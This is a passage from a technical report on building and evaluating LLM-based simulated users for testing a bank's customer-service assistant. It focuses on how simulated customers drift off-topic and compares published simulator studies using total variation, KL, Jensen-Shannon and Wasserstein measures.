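These settings suit an experiment about revealing a task gradually, but they would distort a study of drift. The minimum length rules out "ok" and "thanks", which many real customers send. Blocking "I" prevents openings such as "I lost my husband in January". The missing end marker is probably the most serious problem. A customer who learns that her card will arrive on Thursday would normally leave, but this simulator has to keep writing, and some of the extra messages might look like drift. A bank should allow the end marker and check how each filter affects the number of off-script turns.

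### Why one intent can hide drift

WildChat users often change the subject, but a summary of the whole conversation can already include the new subject in the user's intent. In one of the examples that the researchers gave GPT-4o, a user asks whether a particular medicine causes weight gain, then whether antihistamines do, and finally how much weight they could lose by cutting out sugar for 40 days. The sample summary covers medicines as well as ways to lose weight.

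A summary of the card customer's conversation might similarly list both finding her card and asking about a loan. After many such examples, the model is likely to learn that users raise the subjects in their intent. If the tester then gives it an intent that mentions only the card, it will probably rarely ask about a loan.

Leaving the loan out of the summary should have the opposite effect. The model could learn how often customers with a card enquiry also ask for a loan, and what comes before they do. A bank that wants its model to change topic unprompted should therefore write each intent from the customer's first message alone. A prompted simulator, by contrast, needs every goal in its instructions. *Flipping the Dialogue* doesn't compare these ways of writing intents.

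UserLM-8b adds demands that its intent doesn't contain, as the earlier maths and coding figures show, but most of them belong to the original task, so they are not much like drift. About a third were sample test cases, a fifth concerned names, such as calling a function "rabbit", and another fifth restricted how to write the code.

The test of whether the simulator keeps to the intent penalizes it for following the assistant onto a new topic. In one example, the user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments. The simulator passes if it repeats or rephrases the question and fails if it takes up the suggestion. The judging model has no category for a user who responds by asking about something else.

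The researchers argue that a user needs "a certain stubbornness" about the original intent. That makes sense for a simulator that has to finish a maths problem, but real customers sometimes accept an assistant's suggestion. Without a score for real users, we can't tell whether a simulator that scores 94.7% is too stubborn. A developer who picks the simulator with the highest score may choose one that drifts less than people do.

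### Tracking and rewarding the goal

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* treats departures from the goal as errors that training should remove. The researchers examined about 50 conversations in which small prompted models played customers. Of the failures they found, 33% involved confusing parts of the goal, 23% involved contradicting the instructions, and 21% involved ending the conversation too early or continuing until the limit. The rest came from running out of turns or focusing too much on one part of the goal.

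The proposed remedy splits the goal into parts, and a language model updates the status of each part after every turn:

- Tasks and requirements start as incomplete. They become complete when the user achieves them, or attempted if the user has tried but the agent can't or won't help.
- Preferences start as misaligned and become aligned once the user expresses them.
- Facts about the user and rules for their behaviour start as aligned, and switch permanently to misaligned if the user contradicts them.

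Training then has three stages. In the first, the simulator gets the latest list of statuses before it writes each message. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the resulting conversations, including the simulator's reasoning about the goal, so that it can keep track of the goal without the list. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for satisfying more parts of the goal. The paper reports that the average success rate rose by up to 5.4 percentage points with the list alone, 11.0 after fine-tuning and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did about as well after this training as models with 70 billion or more did without it.

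This tracking is useful for drift that the tester has planned. If the card customer's goal includes a loan as a task, the tracker marks it as attempted when the assistant declines, and the simulator can go on to ask about Thursday. The simulator should also be less likely to forget the loan, the way Kim and colleagues' simulated passenger forgot the extra bag. For the widow, the tester has to make mentioning her husband's death a requirement. If the tester lists the death only as a fact about her, its status is "aligned" from the start and stays that way even if she never mentions it.

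Unplanned drift is likely to become rarer, because a loan request that isn't in the goal earns no reward and uses up a turn that could have earned some. The reward also trains out ordinary human lapses, such as forgetting to ask a second question or giving up after one refusal.

Strict goal-keeping is a problem mainly when the choice of which customers drift is left to the model. The tester can make that choice instead. The bank can put a loan into 4% of the goals, as in its log, and then reward the simulator for carrying out whatever goal it gets.

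### Labels that contain the future

Another way to control a trained user model is to label each logged conversation "went off-topic" or "stayed on topic" and train the model with these labels, so that a tester can request either kind. But like the profiles taken from finished conversations, these labels depend on what happened later in the conversation, including what the old assistant said. *Controllable User Simulation* calls the resulting error look-ahead bias.

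Suppose the bank's old assistant offered further help in half of its conversations and said goodbye in the rest. Of the customers who got the offer, 10% went off-topic, compared with 2% of those who didn't. In a log of 1,000 conversations, 60 customers went off-topic, 50 with the offer and 10 without it. The bank trains a simulator with the labels and then assigns "went off-topic" to 6% of its simulated customers.

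| Assistant | Real customers off-topic, per 1,000 | Simulated customers off-topic, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, offers help half the time | 60 | 60 |
| New version, always offers help | 100 | 60 |
| New version, never offers help | 20 | 60 |

The simulation produces the same result for every version of the assistant. In the training data, every customer labeled "went off-topic" eventually did, including the few who heard only goodbye from the assistant. The simulator therefore learned to change the subject whenever it is given that label, whatever the assistant says, and never to do so when given the other label.

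The paper shows that each assistant reply a multiplies the probability of a given conversation by

P(z | h, u) / P(z | h, u, a)

relative to its real probability, where z is the label, h the conversation so far and u the user's latest message. Both probabilities come from the old assistant's log. For a customer who goes off-topic after an offer, the factor is 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.6, so the simulation produces too few of these conversations. After a goodbye it is 0.06 / 0.02, which makes them three times too common. The factor is 1 only if the reply provides no information about the label.

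Errors can also build up over a conversation when the new assistant behaves differently from the old one. Correcting for this means weighting each simulated conversation, and the variance of the weights is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1 after T turns, where η is the smallest mismatch that a turn adds. If η is 0.125, as in one of the paper's examples, the variance is at least 0.42 after three turns and 1.57 after eight. Longer conversations, which give a customer more chances to drift, are therefore the least reliable.

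### Labelling one turn at a time

The paper's main remedy is to describe the user's state at each turn. A language model reads the log only up to and including a given user message, then records the user's mood, mental effort and current aim. The simulator learns to write this state first and then the message. In the card example, it could learn that "wants something else" follows an offer 10% of the time and a goodbye 2% of the time. It would then produce about 100 off-topic customers per 1,000 with the new assistant that makes an offer and 20 with the one that says goodbye.

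On WildChat, the researchers compared simulators trained this way with simulators trained on a summary of the finished conversation or with no description.

| Source of conversations | Turns | Words per turn | User refines the request | Highly detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.31 | 113.3 | 48.4% | 11.5% |
| Trained on summaries of finished conversations | 7.37 | 81.4 | 28.7% | 24.5% |
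| Trained on turn-by-turn states | 4.78 | 109.5 | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| Trained with no description | 3.55 | 85.6 | 32.3% | 11.3% |

Turn-by-turn states brought simulated conversations close to the length of real ones. But the simulated users still refined their requests much less often than real people and wrote almost twice as many highly detailed ones, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that the states also resolve the changes in users' behaviour.

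The results were better in a second experiment, with assistants that helped people shop for shoes. The simulators trained on conversations with nine assistants and then talked to four others. Some also received the assistant's system prompt, so that they could learn how people react to different styles. With a very terse new assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, while one with both turn-by-turn states and the system prompt wrote 11.8. In conversations of six or more turns, the standard simulator's total word count had 7.19 times the variance of real users', compared with 1.07 times for the combined simulator.

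Turn-by-turn states make off-script testing harder because the tester can no longer tell the simulated customer to go off-topic at some point. Fixed rules for how the customer reacts could restore some of this control. The paper proves that such rules avoid look-ahead bias if the simulator learns them correctly, but doesn't test whether a simulator can learn them.

### Does a trained user produce a better assistant?

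*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested simulators by training assistants with them and having people judge the results. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play the user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat.

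In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator beat the original 50.6% of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the original 58.1% of the time and the one trained with the prompted simulator 57.3% of the time.

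Making the prompted simulator more realistic improved the assistant trained with it. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the original assistant met 51.1% of the benchmark's checklist items. Training with the basic prompted simulator raised this to 53.6%. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised it to 56.6%, and giving the simulator varied personas raised it to 57.7%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. Using a larger model for the prompted simulator made no significant difference, but a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator raised the score to 64.8%.

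The researchers also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. When the basic prompted simulator played the user, the assistants from the two kinds of training scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. A bank that trains and tests its assistant with the same prompted simulator would miss this difference.

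These results are strong evidence for learning from real users, but they don't isolate drift. People chose their writing task from a list, and no operator limited what the assistants were for. The benefit was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference in maths and coding. A card assistant's conversations include both routine look-ups and open-ended replies to someone like the widow, so the benefit might come mainly in the off-script part.

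### Hidden reactions and explicit directions

A user's message doesn't always show what they thought of the last answer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains simulators to write a hidden evaluation before each message, consisting of a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a reaction. In most comparisons, these simulators wrote more like real users than simulators trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but they were slightly worse at criticising the assistant when real users did. The ratings can also serve as the reward when training an assistant, which Naous and colleagues say cuts the computation by more than half.

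The reaction can be critique, praise or neutral. Changes of topic and ordinary follow-up questions both count as neutral, so the label doesn't distinguish the woman who asks for a loan from one who asks what time the post comes. A bank could add "raises something new" as a fourth reaction and use the rating to see whether customers change the subject more often after good answers or bad ones.

In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the tester choose one of six directions for each turn, such as correcting the assistant, supplying information or starting a new goal, and the simulator generates the message. It followed the direction 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a prompted GPT-4o and 44.9% for UserLM-8b, which had no training with such directions. The model that judged these results also provided the training signal, so the simulator may have learned some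 of the judge's biases.

The direction to start a new goal is the closest of the six to drift, and a program could send it when the assistant offers further help. But the customer might choose an on-script goal, such as activating her card, so the tester would still have to tell her to ask about the loan. The simulator's errors also add up over a conversation. When Wang and colleagues gave it a direction at every turn, it followed all of them in only 58% of conversations.

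### Tuning a model on an operator's own logs

A bank with enough conversations could train a user model on its own customers, who know they are talking to a bank. *Development of an Evaluation System for a Fan-Engagement Chat Application* (Fujita, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a small attempt of this kind. OSHIAI is a Japanese app in which fans chat with bots modelled on real idols, streamers and other performers. The company took its chat logs from August 2025, replaced personal information with a placeholder, and fine-tuned a model with 270 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of UserLM-8b. The company used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged.

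The tuned model learned how fans talk, including their role-play and their expressions of love and support for the performer. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash held steadier conversations but kept to popular anime and didn't role-play, although many of the app's users do. However, the tuned model often wrote nonsense and sometimes printed the placeholder instead of a name.

The simulator's failures also affected the bots' ratings. Each simulator had a ten-turn conversation with each of five bots, and a language model rated the bots from 1 to 5. One idol bot got 5 for variety when talking to Gemini and 1 when talking to the tuned model. The scores are weak evidence about which bot is better, because there was only one conversation per pair and there were no human ratings for comparison, but they do show that an incoherent simulated user can greatly lower a bot's rating.

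A bank preparing its own data could keep the messages natural by replacing each name or number with an invented one instead of a placeholder. It would still have to check that the model doesn't reproduce customers' real details. The bank should also use the same form of prompt in training and in use. The fan-chat model was trained with English instructions but then given Japanese ones. The results for UserLM-8b suggest starting from a larger base model.

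Fujita and colleagues think the wide mix of conversations made their model unstable, and suggest grouping conversations by use and tuning a model on each group. Grouping could remove topic drift from the training data. A conversation that moves from a late card to a car loan doesn't fit neatly into either a card group or a loan group, and splitting it in two would lose the moment when the customer changed the subject. The bank should keep conversations whole, including the last reply before the customer left.

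The log should store the system prompt in force for each conversation. Logs from several versions of the assistant are especially useful, because the user model can learn how customers react to different replies. If the assistant has always ended with an offer of help, the log contains no evidence of what customers do without one.

Training a model on rare kinds of drift takes a large log. At the rates in the invented table, 10,000 conversations contain about 400 requests for another bank service, 150 personal disclosures and 50 unrelated requests. The bank has to set some conversations aside for testing, and should split them by customer, as the UserLM-8b researchers did. That might leave around 40 unrelated requests for training, which are too few to teach a model the range of things people might ask, and it may repeat the ones it has seen. For that category, the bank could add the unrelated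 request as a planned goal and have the tuned model write the card enquiry.

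## Measuring how far simulated conversations are from real ones

Once the bank has a set of simulated conversations, from a prompted simulator or a trained user model, it needs to know how closely they match its log. The realism gap is the measured difference between the distributions of simulated and real user behaviour, so it can only be measured on a whole set. If 17 in 100 simulated customers ask for another service but only 4 in 100 real ones do, the set is unrealistic, even though every conversation in it could have happened. Someone reading a single conversation would miss this, because a message like "while im here can I borrow about 4000 for a car" is plausible on its own.

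### Comparing the mix of drift

Suppose the bank's simulator produces the shares below. The real shares come from the earlier invented log, and the simulated ones are also invented.

| What the customer does | Real share | Simulated share | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in scope | 94.0% | 80.0% | −14.0 |
| Asks for another bank service | 4.0% | 17.0% | +13.0 |
| Discloses something personal | 1.5% | 1.0% | −0.5 |
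| Makes an unrelated request | 0.5% | 2.0% | +1.5 |

The simplest measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

where P(k) is the real share of category k and Q(k) is its simulated share. Here it is ½ × (14 + 13 + 0.5 + 1.5), or 14.5 percentage points. The tester would have to move 14.5% of the simulated conversations into other categories to match the log. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* uses the same quantity the other way up, adding the smaller of the two shares in each category to get a score out of 100. The bank's set would score 85.5.

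Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, compares the ratios of the shares. The forward version averages the logarithm of the ratio over real conversations, and the backward version averages it over simulated ones:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k) / Q(k))

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(k) ln(Q(k) / P(k))

Forward and backward KL are both zero when the shares match. We use natural logarithms, so the values are in nats. With the terms in the same order as the table's categories, forward KL is 0.152 − 0.058 + 0.006 − 0.007 = 0.093 nats, and backward KL is −0.129 + 0.246 − 0.004 + 0.028 = 0.141 nats.

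Forward KL is high when the simulator rarely does something that real users often do, and backward KL is high when it often does something they rarely do. The bank's backward KL is higher than its forward KL, mainly because too many simulated customers want another service. Its forward KL comes mostly from having too few simulated customers who stay in scope, so a tester should look at the individual terms before concluding that the simulator misses some kind of drift.

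Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JS, compares each set of shares with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The bank's JS is 0.027 nats. The highest possible value is ln 2, about 0.693, which occurs when the two sets have no category in common.

The measures can disagree about rare kinds of drift. Suppose the simulator stops producing personal disclosures, and those customers stay in scope instead. The simulated shares become 81%, 17%, 0% and 2%.

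| Measure | With 1% disclosures | With no disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 14.5 points | 14.5 points |
| Forward KL | 0.093 | Infinite |
| Backward KL | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.027 | 0.032 |

Total variation stays the same because the in-scope share moves one point closer to the log while the disclosure share moves one point further away. A tester who reported only total variation wouldn't notice that the simulation no longer included any widows. Forward KL becomes infinite because it divides by the simulated share, which is now zero.

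Testers usually avoid the infinity by smoothing, which adds a small amount to every category, but the result depends on the amount. If none of 250 simulated conversations contains a disclosure, adding half a conversation to each category makes the disclosure term 0.030 nats, while adding a hundredth makes it 0.089. It is clearer to report total variation and list the missing categories by name.

Chance alone produces some distance. Two random samples of 1,000 real conversations with these shares would differ by about 1.1 points of total variation on average, or 1.8 points if one sample had only 250. The bank's distance of 14.5 points is well above both.

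The same labeller should mark both the real and the simulated conversations, without knowing which are real. Otherwise, a difference between labellers could look like a difference between customers. If the tester has oversampled rare kinds of drift, the simulated set also needs reweighting before the comparison. If the tester set the share of each kind of drift through the simulated customers' goals, by giving 4% of them the goal of asking for a loan, a good match mainly confirms that the simulator followed its instructions. In that case, comparing how the drift happens is more informative.

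### When drift starts and how long it lasts

Suppose that among real customers who drift, 30% do so in their second message, 40% in their third, 20% in their fourth and 10% in their fifth. One simulator matches these figures, except that the 30% who should drift in their second message do so in their third. Another delays the same 30% until their eighth. Total variation is 30 points for both, although the second simulator is much further off.

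Wasserstein distance takes this into account by measuring how far the shares have to move:

W(P, Q) = min Σ γ(s, t) |s − t|

where γ(s, t) is the share moved from turn s to turn t, and the minimum is over all the ways of turning one distribution into the other. For turn numbers, there is a simpler formula:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F(t) − G(t)|

where F(t) and G(t) are the shares of real and simulated drifts that have started by turn t. The first simulator moves 30% of drifts by one turn, a distance of 0.3 turns. The second moves them by six, a distance of 1.8 turns. Wasserstein distance is less useful for kinds of drift, because the tester would have to decide how far a loan is from a bereavement.

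The same distance can be used to compare how long drifts last. If 70% of real drifts last one turn, 20% last two and 10% last three, while the simulated shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is 0.5 turns. This doesn't show which drifts are longer, so the tester should also report the averages, which are 1.4 turns for real customers and 1.9 for simulated ones. The share of customers who return to their card enquiry is a single proportion, so the tester can compare it directly.

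Differences in conversation length complicate these comparisons. If customers have a 2% chance of going off-script at each message after the first, about 4% of those who send three messages will drift, compared with nearly 10% of those who send six. A simulator whose conversations run too long will therefore drift in too many of them, even if its chance of drifting at each turn is right. Comparing the turn-by-turn chances, as the tester did with the log, separates errors in length from errors in the tendency to drift. A limit on the number of turns makes some drifts appear too short, because it cuts off any still under way.

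### Comparing 24 simulators with WildChat users

The bank's comparison requires someone to choose the categories first. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, let the data supply them. Their method has five steps:

1. Take 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations from WildChat. Give the user's goal from each one to a simulator, which then talks to an assistant.
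2. Have a language model describe how the user behaves in every real and simulated conversation. It covers the user's requests, responses, background information and style, and labels what each message does, such as asking or confirming. It leaves out the subject of the conversation.
3. Use an embedding model to turn each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
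4. Sort the descriptions into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
5. Calculate what share of the real and simulated conversations falls into each cluster, then compare the shares using forward KL, backward KL and JS.

Someone debugging a spreadsheet and someone building a web page should be in the same cluster if both give terse orders and correct the assistant's mistakes. To check the clusters, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

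Describing behaviour before embedding makes a big difference. When the researchers skipped this step and embedded the raw conversations, GPT-5.4's JS on coding fell from 0.248 to 0.054. They attribute the apparent similarity to shared words and subjects, which are to be expected when the simulators work from the real users' goals.

The researchers tested 22 general models with prompts and two trained user models. For comparison, they measured the distance between the real users and a second group of real users with similar goals. The table gives the JS for some of the simulators and for pairs of simulators, with one of the two chosen at random to play the user in each conversation.

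| Source of conversations | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Of the prompted simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest to real users on both tasks, but it was still far from them. With 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations in each set, chance alone would produce a JS of about 0.025, so the two groups of real users were about as close as the method can detect. The bank's JS of 0.027 isn't comparable with these results because the bank has only four broad categories.

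UserLM-8b scored lowest on writing of any single simulator, but Mehri and colleagues warn that its WildChat training data overlaps with the conversations in this test. The other trained model, humanlm-opinion, scored 0.247 on coding and 0.531 on writing.

Mixing two simulators helped most when they behaved differently and were about equally far from real users. UserLM-8b differed most from the other simulators. Mixing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a JS on writing 0.010 lower than UserLM-8b's alone, but on coding the mixture did slightly worse than Gemini alone. Pairing two similar simulators, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemma model, gave a worse result than Gemma alone on both tasks. The gains are small compared with the remaining gap between simulated and real users. A mixture can also match the average for real users when neither simulator behaves like them. If one of the bank's simulators never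 drifts and the other drifts 12% of the time, using each for half of the conversations gives the real rate of 6%.

The clusters also help identify how simulated users differ from real ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the clusters with too few simulated users were full of terse, businesslike exchanges, while those with too many were marked by thanks, greetings and enthusiasm. Its JS was 0.202 for how users gave background information, but 0.550 for communication style.

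A tester can use the study's KL figures to compare the simulators in the study, but not to compare them with a simulator tested elsewhere. JS can never exceed a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the two KL figures are 0.261 and 0.265, so JS should be at most about 0.13, but the study reports 0.248. The researchers smoothed their KL-based measures, which probably explains the mismatch.

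Part of the gap may also come from the difference in assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people adjust to the assistant they are using. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference. The bank can avoid the problem by running its simulator against the same version of the assistant that produced the log.

### Nubank's card-delivery assistant

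Alcobaça and colleagues made that kind of comparison for four successive versions of Nubank's card-delivery assistant, using 1,000 real conversations and 250 from Snowglobe, a commercial simulator, for each version. Snowglobe reads a description of the assistant and its tools, plans a range of customers and writing styles, and invents the results of the assistant's look-ups so that the bank's real systems aren't involved. Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, co-wrote the paper with Nubank and has an interest in the outcome, although the paper also reports results unfavorable to the product.

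The least flattering concern length. In the table, words are the total for the customer's side of the conversation.

| Measure | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Median words | 19 | 111 |
| At most 50 words | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| At least 200 words | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median messages | 3 | 6 |
| At most two messages | 36.8% | 16.4% |

A quarter of the simulated customers sent exactly eight messages, which was the limit, so some would probably have gone on for longer.

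The researchers also embedded whole conversations and compared the average embedding of each set. For every version, the simulated conversations were closer to the real ones than 226 off-topic production conversations were. This test is easy to pass, because a simulator told to ask about cards should sound more like a card customer than someone discussing another subject. Using the raw text also has the weakness that Mehri and colleagues found. Finally, averages obscure the mix of conversations, since a few loan requests or bereavements hardly change the average of 250 conversations.

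In a blinded test, seven Nubank specialists labelled 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with the fourth version. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones but mistook 15 of the simulated ones (30%) for real. With so few conversations, the true rate of mistaking simulations for real could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

The specialists were right 77% of the time overall. Classifying a conversation as real whenever the customer wrote at most 50 words is a crude rule, but it would be right about 83% of the time on an equal mix of real and simulated conversations from all four versions. People who judge the plausibility of individual conversations can miss a difference that is obvious from word counts.

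The paper's main evidence that Snowglobe is useful comes from ranking the four versions. A language model applied five pass-or-fail checks to each conversation, such as whether the assistant confirmed the customer's details and whether its replies were concise. The researchers averaged the failures to score each version, and did the same with a simpler simulator that used a prompted GPT-5.6 model.

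| Source of conversations | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 0.408 | 0.437 | 0.363 | 0.297 |
| Snowglobe | 0.331 | 0.556 | 0.338 | 0.303 |
| Simple prompted simulator | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.379 | 0.457 |

Snowglobe correctly ranked the fourth version first and the second version last, and swapped only the other two. The simple simulator ranked the fourth version last. Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.74 between Snowglobe and real customers. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of versions, was 0.67.

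The correlation rests on only four versions, though the paper calls it high. Four versions make six pairs, and a τ of 0.67 means that five of the six were in the right order. A random ranking would do at least that well one time in six. The sizes of the differences are less reliable than the order. Between the first and fourth versions, failure scores fell by 0.111 with real customers but by only 0.028 with simulated ones, so a team that relied on the simulation would have greatly underestimated the improvement.

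Nubank then used Snowglobe to choose among five versions of a broader card-management assistant. The chosen version transferred customers to a person unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In a live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for human support was 4.9 percentage points higher with this version than with the old card-delivery assistant. But the live test didn't include the other four versions, so it can't confirm that the simulation picked the best one. In a later, more relevant live test, an open-weight model chosen after simulated tests and further prompt changes raised the same share by 8.82 points over the model it replaced, with no significant change in customer satisfaction.

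### How simulated users react to a worse assistant

A simulator can match logged conversations with one assistant and still fail with another, as the simulators trained on look-ahead labels did. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this by collecting 4,146 conversations with two shopping assistants, one of them deliberately bad. The bad assistant misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and had a degraded product search. The researchers paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes, and randomly assigned a fifth of the tasks to the bad assistant without telling the participants.

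After each task, the participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. A realistic simulator's ratings should change in the same directions by about the same amounts.

The researchers tested three simulators based on Gemini models. One had only a prompt, another also saw three similar real conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on real conversations. For the main test, those real conversations came only from the good assistant. The simulators then talked to the bad assistant, and the researchers compared them with the people who had used it.

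The table gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two distributions. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Behaviour with the bad assistant | Prompt only | Real examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
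| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |
| Anything not fitting the other labels | 0.357 | 0.256 | 0.137 |

The simulators that learned from real conversations were closer to people on most measures, even though the data they learned from included no conversations with the bad assistant. In a shorter account, also called *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe the prompt-only simulator as unnaturally polite and patient. The fine-tuned simulator was still far from realistic in how long it continued conversations.

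Oddly, the simulator fine-tuned only on the good assistant's conversations was closer to the bad assistant's users than the one fine-tuned on the whole dataset, which includes those users. This was true on eight of the eleven measures in the full comparison. Variation between training runs might explain it, in which case small differences between simulators in the table mean little.

A simulator that is irritable with everyone would look realistic next to real users of the bad assistant, even though it doesn't react to the assistant as they do. A tester should therefore also compare the change between assistants. In the earlier example of look-ahead bias, the bank's simulator was only 4 points from the real rate with each new version, but it missed the whole 8-point difference between them. If the bank has logs from two versions, it can run this test by building the simulator from one log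 and comparing it with the other.

Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones. It was right about 99% of the time, and a much simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of words reached 92%. The first classifier gave simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being real. A score this close to zero for every simulator doesn't help in choosing between them. Classifiers also learn the faults of the particular simulator they are trained on. One trained to detect the prompted simulator classified about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as real.

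Users' reactions are hard to judge from a transcript. A language model's satisfaction ratings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.165 with the participants' own ratings, and human readers did no better, at 0.155. The model and the readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.579. A tester can use such ratings to compare how satisfied real and simulated users sound, but the ratings don't reliably show how satisfied any one customer was.

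### Testing the measures with planted failures

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tests whether measures like these can detect a bad simulator. The researchers replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, documents and designs. They then planted ten kinds of failure, such as giving the simulated user a different goal, making it approve broken work or stopping it early. Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected five or six of the ten. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but it had an advantage because they also chose the failures.

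When 10% to 50% of the simulated users approved broken work, even the new set's four measures for comparing whole populations could not tell the altered sets from unaltered ones better than chance. When all the users approved broken work, the comparison of dialogue acts separated the two perfectly.

Stopping simulated users early never reliably lowered the population scores. The unaltered simulator sent more messages than real users, so cutting its conversations short made their length more realistic. The same could happen with Nubank's simulated customers. Ending every conversation after three messages would bring the median message count into line with the log, and would also remove any drift that started later.

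These results are a good reason to check individual conversations too, even though such checks can't detect a wrong mix of conversations. The bank can check each conversation against its existing record of the simulated customer's planned goals and triggers. The most realistic simulator also may not be the most useful. Of the six simulators in the study, the one that behaved most like real users was not the one that best reproduced the ranking of agents.

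### Which methods measure drift

Only the comparison of labelled shares, start turns and durations directly measures drift from an operator's purpose, because the labeller checks each message against the system prompt. None of the published studies described here reports this comparison. They measure general behaviour, as do Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index and RealSim's eight dimensions.

In Mehri and colleagues' method, a model is instructed to describe each request, including whether the user brings up needs beyond the main goal. But that goal is a summary of the whole conversation, so it can already include the new subject, as can the intents used to train UserLM-8b. WildChat has no operator's purpose that could replace the goal as the reference point. The bank could give the describing model its assistant's system prompt and have it identify messages outside the assistant's purpose.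 It could then cluster the descriptions of those messages separately, so that the many ordinary card enquiries don't obscure them.

In ConvApparel, off-script messages would probably fall under the catch-all label. The classifier's instructions also list tangents and unrelated questions as signs of a human user, so a classifier that follows them could give a higher score to a simulator that goes off topic more than people do.

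Nubank's study is the easiest to extend, because the researchers already have the assistant's system prompts, real conversations with four versions of it, and matching simulated conversations. Labelling the off-script turns in both sets would give a drift rate for each version. The 250 simulated conversations per version would be enough to detect a difference as large as 17% versus 4%, but too few to measure the rate of unrelated requests.

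## Where simulated users differ from people

Two large studies compare simulated users with people, one on customer-service tasks and the other in general-purpose chat. Neither measures drift, but both measure how much users say at once, how they react to mistakes, and other habits that affect how hard it is for the assistant to notice and answer an off-script turn.

### People in the simulator's place

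Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer in τ-bench. Each participant got written instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and typed the customer's messages to an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, which gave 495 conversations, and participants rated the agent in a survey afterwards. The researchers also ran 31 language models as simulated customers, with the same tasks, agent and survey.

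To compare the simulators, the study introduces the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100:

- communication style, such as message length and politeness
- information pattern, or how much the user reveals and how early
- clarification, which covers questions, uncertainty and pushback
- error reaction, which covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach
- outcome, or whether the agent succeeds about as often as it does with people
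- ratings, or whether the simulator's survey answers match people's

The first four come from word lists and text patterns. For each measure, the Sørensen–Dice formula compares the simulator's average, M, with people's average, H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48 out of 100 (2 × 15.3 / 64.3). The formula compares only averages. If 15% of people were always polite and the rest never were, a simulator that made every customer polite 15% of the time would still score 100.

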